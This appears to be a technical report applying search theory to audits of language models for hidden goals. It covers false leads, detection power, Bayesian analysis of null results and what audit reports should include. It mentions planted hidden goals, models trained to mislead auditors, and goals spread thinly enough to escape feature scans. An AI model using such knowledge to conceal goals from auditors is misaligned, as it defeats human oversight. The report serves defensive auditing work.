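Taylor and colleagues' harmless models had habits chosen to mislead the auditors, whereas an ordinary model's quirks don't come from an opponent. The auditors raised no false alarms in the trial game, where the three harmless models had no such habits, but raised false alarms on all three in the final game. Treutlein and colleagues' harmless models also behaved worse than the released model. An ordinary audit may therefore have fewer false leads than either game.

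Whether an auditor should accept a lead also depends on how likely it thinks a hidden goal is. The AuditBench agent knows that its target has a planted behaviour and must make its guesses even if it has found nothing convincing. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* tells its auditor that the model may be harmless, but also instructs it to commit to the most likely hidden behaviour even on weak evidence. An auditor who thinks that one model in a hundred has a hidden goal should accept far fewer leads.

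In one respect, the games could underestimate the rate of false leads. Narrow training makes the planted subject stand out, so a larger share of the features on a list of active ones may relate to it. A large production model has features for far more harmless subjects, and a goal spread thinly through the network would not push those features down the list.

Researchers can measure false-lead rates by auditing clean models under the same rules. The auditor must not be able to tell the clean models from the others by some side effect of the planting. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the auditor, GPT-6 Astra, can only send inputs to a medical prediction model and read the outputs. To guard against such side effects, the researchers added each flaw inside the tool that returns the outputs and checked, for all 32 models, that a flawed model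 answers in the same form as its clean counterpart, even when a call fails.

The main obstacle to measuring an auditor's false-alarm rate is the number of clean models required. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor raised no firm alarm on two harmless models, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78 per cent. To show that the rate is below 10 per cent, an auditor would have to examine about 30 different clean models without a false alarm. At the 32 person-hours per model spent in Taylor and colleagues' first phase, this would take 960 person-hours. Agents could do it much more easily. Sheshadri and colleagues' main comparison took more than 11,000 runs, all on models with a planted behaviour, and 16 runs on each of 30 clean models would add only 480 runs for each set of tools.

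## What an audit that finds nothing supports

An audit that finds no hidden goal makes such a goal less likely, but how much less depends on the chance that the audit would have found one if it existed. False contacts reduce this chance because they take time away from scanning and because the auditor may dismiss the real target as another false contact. She also rarely has time to confirm or refute every contact, so some remain unresolved when the audit ends. The examples below use invented numbers, and the arithmetic is this report's own.

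### Overall detection power

An audit finds the goal only if the scan raises it as a contact and the investigation then identifies it as the goal. If P is the chance that the scan raises the goal and s is the chance that the investigation then identifies it, the *overall detection power* is P × s. In the earlier example with one noise contact per hour of scanning, P was 0.71 for a 100-hour audit, so if s is 0.8, the power is 0.71 × 0.8 = 0.57.

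Let g be the probability of a hidden goal before the audit. By Bayes' rule, an audit that finds nothing changes this to

g(1 − Ps)/(1 − gPs).

If g is 20 per cent, the null result lowers it to about 10 per cent. An auditor who counted all 100 hours as scanning and assumed that she never dismisses a real target would put the power at 0.99 and report that the null result lowers g to about 0.2 per cent.

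Wrong dismissals also limit what a longer audit can achieve. The table continues the example with more hours.

| Hours of audit | Chance that the scan raises the goal | Probability of a goal after a null result, s = 0.8 | The same, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| 200 | 0.92 | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| 400 | 0.99 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| No limit | 1 | 4.8% | 0% |

If the auditor recognises only 80 per cent of real targets, continuing the search from hour 200 to hour 400 gains her very little, and she would do better to use that time to check the candidates she dismissed.

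The register of harmless features makes a wrong dismissal permanent. Without a register, the auditor investigates the goal again each time the scan flags it. If those investigations were independent, the power in the 100-hour example would be 0.63 instead of 0.57, but they probably aren't, because an auditor who has misread a feature once is likely to misread it again. The audit would be more likely to find the goal if a second person re-examined a sample of the register without seeing the original reasons for dismissal.

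The formula also assumes that the auditor never reports a hidden goal in a harmless model. If she does so for 30 per cent of harmless models, fewer of them produce a null result, so a null result is weaker evidence that a model is harmless. In the example, the probability of a hidden goal would then fall only to 13 per cent.

### Contacts that are still open

A report of "nothing found" can also mean that the auditor ran out of time with several contacts unresolved. Stone and Stanshine derived the probability that such a contact is the target, and McCray restates their formula. For an open contact i, let u_i be the density of the real target at that place, multiplied by the chance that the scan would have raised it there. Let r_i be the same quantity for false targets. If the false targets are Poisson and nobody has begun to investigate the open contacts, the probability that contact i is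 the target is

(u_i/r_i)/(1 − P + Σu_j/r_j),

where the sum covers all open contacts. The term 1 − P is the chance that the scan has not raised the target at all. Contacts that the auditor has identified as false drop out of the formula, because under the Poisson assumption they are equally likely wherever the target is.

Stone and Stanshine assume that the target exists. To allow for a model with no hidden goal, one adds (1 − g)/g to the denominator. The probability that there is a goal, whether among the open contacts or not yet raised, is then

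(1 − P + Σu_j/r_j)/((1 − g)/g + 1 − P + Σu_j/r_j).

Suppose that g is 20 per cent, the scan has covered 70 per cent of the target probability, and the auditor expects ten false targets in the whole region. If real and false targets are distributed the same way and the scan is equally likely to flag either kind, u/r is 1/10 for every contact. With five open contacts, these ratios sum to 0.5, and the probability of a hidden goal is 0.8/4.8 = 16.7 per cent. Each open contact has a 2.1 per cent chance of being the goal, and there is a 6.3 per cent chance that a goal exists and the scan missed it. If the auditor clears all five contacts, the probability of a goal falls to 0.3/4.3 = 7.0 per cent.

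Before any investigation, the only evidence is therefore the number of contacts. Covering 70 per cent of the region should produce seven false targets on average. Seven uninvestigated contacts would leave the probability that a real target exists at 20 per cent, and ten would raise it to 24.5 per cent. Most of the evidence in a null result comes from investigating contacts, so an auditor who scans widely but investigates little has hardly any reason to be reassured.

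The 7.0 per cent figure also assumes that every dismissal is correct. If the auditor would wrongly dismiss the real target one time in five, each cleared contact keeps a fifth of its original weight, and the probability of a goal rises to 9.1 per cent.

An auditor has often worked on a contact for some time before setting it aside. McCray extends the formula to this case using a(w), the chance that w hours are enough to identify a real contact, and A(w), the same chance for a false contact. The extended formula multiplies each contact's ratio u/r by (1 − a(w))/(1 − A(w)). McCray's printed equations swap a and A, which contradicts his definitions.

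The direction matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a real lead took ten hours to confirm on average and a spurious one took 40 to refute. If each of the five contacts is still open after 20 hours of work, the probability of a goal is 9.3 per cent, because the auditor would probably have confirmed a real lead by then. The equations as printed would give 39 per cent. If the goal has a rare trigger and takes 100 hours to confirm, the probability is 19.6 per cent, so the 100 hours spent on the five contacts would have barely changed the auditor's estimate.

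### What an audit report needs to include

A reader can check a null result only if the report gives the quantities in these formulas.

| Entry in the report | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Items scanned, by layer and by set of prompts | See which places the null result covers |
| How often the scan raised planted goals | Estimate P |
| Contacts raised, with the place and time of each | Compare the number with clean models |
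| Contacts cleared, with the reason for each | Distinguish a harmless cause from a mere failure to confirm |
| Contacts still open, with the hours spent on each | Calculate the probability that one of them is the goal |
| Time per contact, for real and spurious leads separately | Estimate what a longer audit would achieve |
| Share of planted targets that the auditor dismissed | Estimate s |
| Share of clean models in which she reported a goal | Correct for false alarms |

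Leaving out the open contacts is probably the easiest way to mislead. Suppose the auditor in the example cleared three of her five contacts and ran out of time for the other two. If she writes only that she investigated three suspicious features and found them harmless, a reader would arrive at 7.0 per cent, when the correct figure is 11.1 per cent.

False targets in a network are unlikely to be Poisson, so the auditor's conclusions can depend on the place and time of each contact, as the best plan does in *Some Search Problems with False Contacts*. An open contact is less suspicious in a layer where she has already cleared 15 others than in a layer with few contacts. A reader who has only the totals can't adjust for this.

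To measure s, the organisers need to mix planted targets into the auditor's list of contacts without telling her which ones they are. Testing whole audits on models with planted goals gives the product P × s, which is enough to interpret a null result but doesn't show whether the auditor should improve the scan or the investigations.

### Where the search model may not fit an audit

The search models assume one target. The formulas above also allow for none, but a network could have several hidden goals. If it had two, and the audit would find each independently with probability 0.57, it would miss both with probability 0.18. A null result would lower a prior of 20 per cent to 4 per cent, so assuming a single goal is the cautious choice when the audit finds nothing.

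When the audit finds something, the same assumption becomes risky, because an auditor who stops at the first goal has learned little about a second. She can finish the planned scan and report a separate null result for any further goals. Her search order may also need to change. Assaf and Zamir (*Optimal Sequential Search*, 1985) studied a searcher who is unsure how objects are distributed among boxes and wants to find one of them. If there is only one object, the searcher should always search the most promising box, but with several objects and more than two boxes, the best order may be very different.

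The theory also treats the detection function as known, either from physics or from repeated tests. Auditors have no physical theory of hidden goals from which to derive this function, and few tests from which to estimate it. Uncertainty about the detection rate always weakens a null result, because a rate below the estimate lowers the chance of detection more than a rate equally far above it raises it. In the 100-hour example, scanning effort z was 1.25. If the auditor's uncertainty about z follows a gamma distribution with that mean and a standard deviation of 0.88, P falls from 0.71 to 0.62. In the 400-hour audit, the same relative uncertainty lowers P from 0.993 to 0.92, which makes a miss twelve times as likely.

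*Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width* (Richardson and Belkin, 1972) gives optimal plans for a sensor of unknown strength. The searcher learns only from failing to find the target, which could mean that she is looking in the wrong place or that her sensor is poor. *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability* (Tatsuno and Kisi, 1982) adds a way to separate the two explanations. In this version, the object may or may not be there. Before looking for it, the searcher scatters dummies that give the same signal as the object. Whenever she detects a dummy, she counts it and puts it back. If dummies keep turning up and the object doesn't, the sensor is working and the object is probably absent.

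In one of their examples, the object is present with probability 0.5 and the searcher wants a 99.9 per cent chance of finding it if it is there. The search takes 13.3 units of time on average without dummies and 4.3 with them, not counting the time needed to put them back. For an 87 per cent chance, the averages are 1.22 without dummies and 1.16 with them. Dummies therefore help most when the searcher wants to be almost certain, as a developer probably would before relying on a null result.

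An auditor can use planted goals as dummies. Suppose she plants one goal in each of four copies of the model and scans every copy for as long as the original. With z at 1.25, she should expect the scans to detect the planted goals a total of five times. Combined with the uncertainty above, five detections would put P at 0.68, and two would put it at 0.48. She doesn't have to investigate anything, since she knows what she planted. But Tatsuno and Kisi's dummies are exactly as detectable as the real object, whereas planted goals may be easier to find than real ones, so few detections are stronger evidence of a poor scan than many detections are of a good one.

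An auditor's probabilities for where a goal would be are harder still to test. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, by the mathematician Liang Hong, shows how they affect the result in an example with two cells and no false contacts. Applied to an audit, the cells could be two layers. If the auditor thinks a goal would be in layer 1 with probability 0.8 and has a total scanning effort of 3, the best plan puts about 2.2 in layer 1 and 0.8 in layer 2. She calculates a detection probability of 0.82. The true probability is 0.89 if the goal is in layer 1 and 0.55 if it is in layer 2. (The paper states the inequality between the calculated and true probabilities the wrong way round, but its formulas give these values.)

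By her calculation, her null result lowers the probability of a goal from a prior of 20 per cent to 4 per cent. For a reader who starts from the same prior but is convinced that such a goal would be in layer 2, the probability is still 10 per cent.

No plan removes this dependence entirely. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, for any probability map there is another that leads to a plan with a higher true chance of success. The later paper adds that a plan with the highest possible true chance would have to put all its effort where the target is, which requires already knowing the location.

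The auditor can, however, make a null result easier to defend by dividing her effort evenly. Her chance of detection is then 0.78 whichever layer the target is in. That is 0.04 lower than the best plan's chance under her own probabilities, but it doesn't depend on them. When some layers contain more false targets than others, equal coverage requires more hours in those layers, so this option can take much more time. She can instead report the detection probability for each layer and let readers apply their own weights.

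A longer search doesn't always correct a poor map. Hong's proof that the true detection probability approaches 1 requires the target to lie somewhere the map allows, and the chance of detecting it there to approach 1 with enough effort. An audit can fail to meet either condition, because the goal may depend on a part of the network that nobody scanned, or take a form that the probes and the autoencoder can't represent. Only a different kind of tool would make these failures less likely. If the auditor gives them a combined chance of 30 per cent, the power in the 100-hour example drops from 0.57 to 0.40, and the null result leaves the probability of a goal at 13 per cent.

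The remaining assumption is that false contacts are independent of the target. This allows cleared contacts to drop out of the open-contact formula. The assumption fails if a hidden goal brings its own false contacts, such as features for concealment. Suppose the scan raises an average of seven false contacts in a clean model and ten in a model with a hidden goal. In the example with 70 per cent coverage, if the scan raises seven contacts and the auditor clears them all, she should put the probability of a goal at 4 per cent, rather than the 7 per cent given by assuming independence. If it raises 12 and she clears them all, she should put the probability at 21 per cent, slightly higher than before the audit.

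Comparing the count with those from clean models solves this problem only if the clean models' counts are close to one another. In the earlier example of five scans, they ranged from 1 to 25, so a count of 12 would be unremarkable. The themes of the cleared contacts may then be more informative than their number, especially if several concern concealment.

### Whether the figures are too precise

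A developer may take "10 per cent" for a measurement, although the auditor guessed g and knows P and s only roughly. She could avoid this by describing her work without giving a probability, but readers will still infer one, and without the calculation they may well assume something close to 0.2 per cent.

The auditor can also avoid some of the guesses. A null result with a power of 0.57 multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by 0.43, whatever the prior odds. If she reports this factor, a reader with a prior of 5 per cent can update to about 2 per cent, and one with a prior of 50 per cent can update to 30 per cent. She can give a range for s. If she recognised eight of ten planted targets, the 95 per cent confidence interval for s is 0.44 to 0.97. With a prior of 20 per cent, the probability of a hidden goal after a null result is then between 7 and 15 per cent, a wide range that still excludes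 0.2 per cent.

Plans can often be compared without knowing g or s. If two plans scan the same places and differ only in how many noise contacts they produce, the one with the higher effective detection rate gives the stronger null result for every value of g and s.

This defence fails when the uncertain quantity differs between the plans. Halving the investigation time in the 100-hour example raises P from 0.71 to 0.86, but if hasty investigations reduce s from 0.8 to below 0.66, the audit as a whole gets worse. If one plan concentrates on early layers and another on late ones, which plan is better depends on where the goal would be, and the auditor knows least about that.

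A range is unreliable when the data behind it come from the wrong population. The interval from 0.44 to 0.97 reflects only chance variation in ten trials. If accidental goals look nothing like planted ones, the true s could lie well outside it. Comparing two plans doesn't solve this problem either, because the better plan may still be unable to detect the goal.

Such doubts weaken strong claims the most. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the auditor's tools can't detect the goal at all. For the audit with a power of 0.57, the probability of a goal after a null result rises only from 9.7 to 10.3 per cent. For an audit with a calculated power of 0.993, it rises from 0.2 to 1.4 per cent. An auditor with rough inputs can therefore claim that a hidden goal is about half as likely as before, but not that it is a hundred times less likely.
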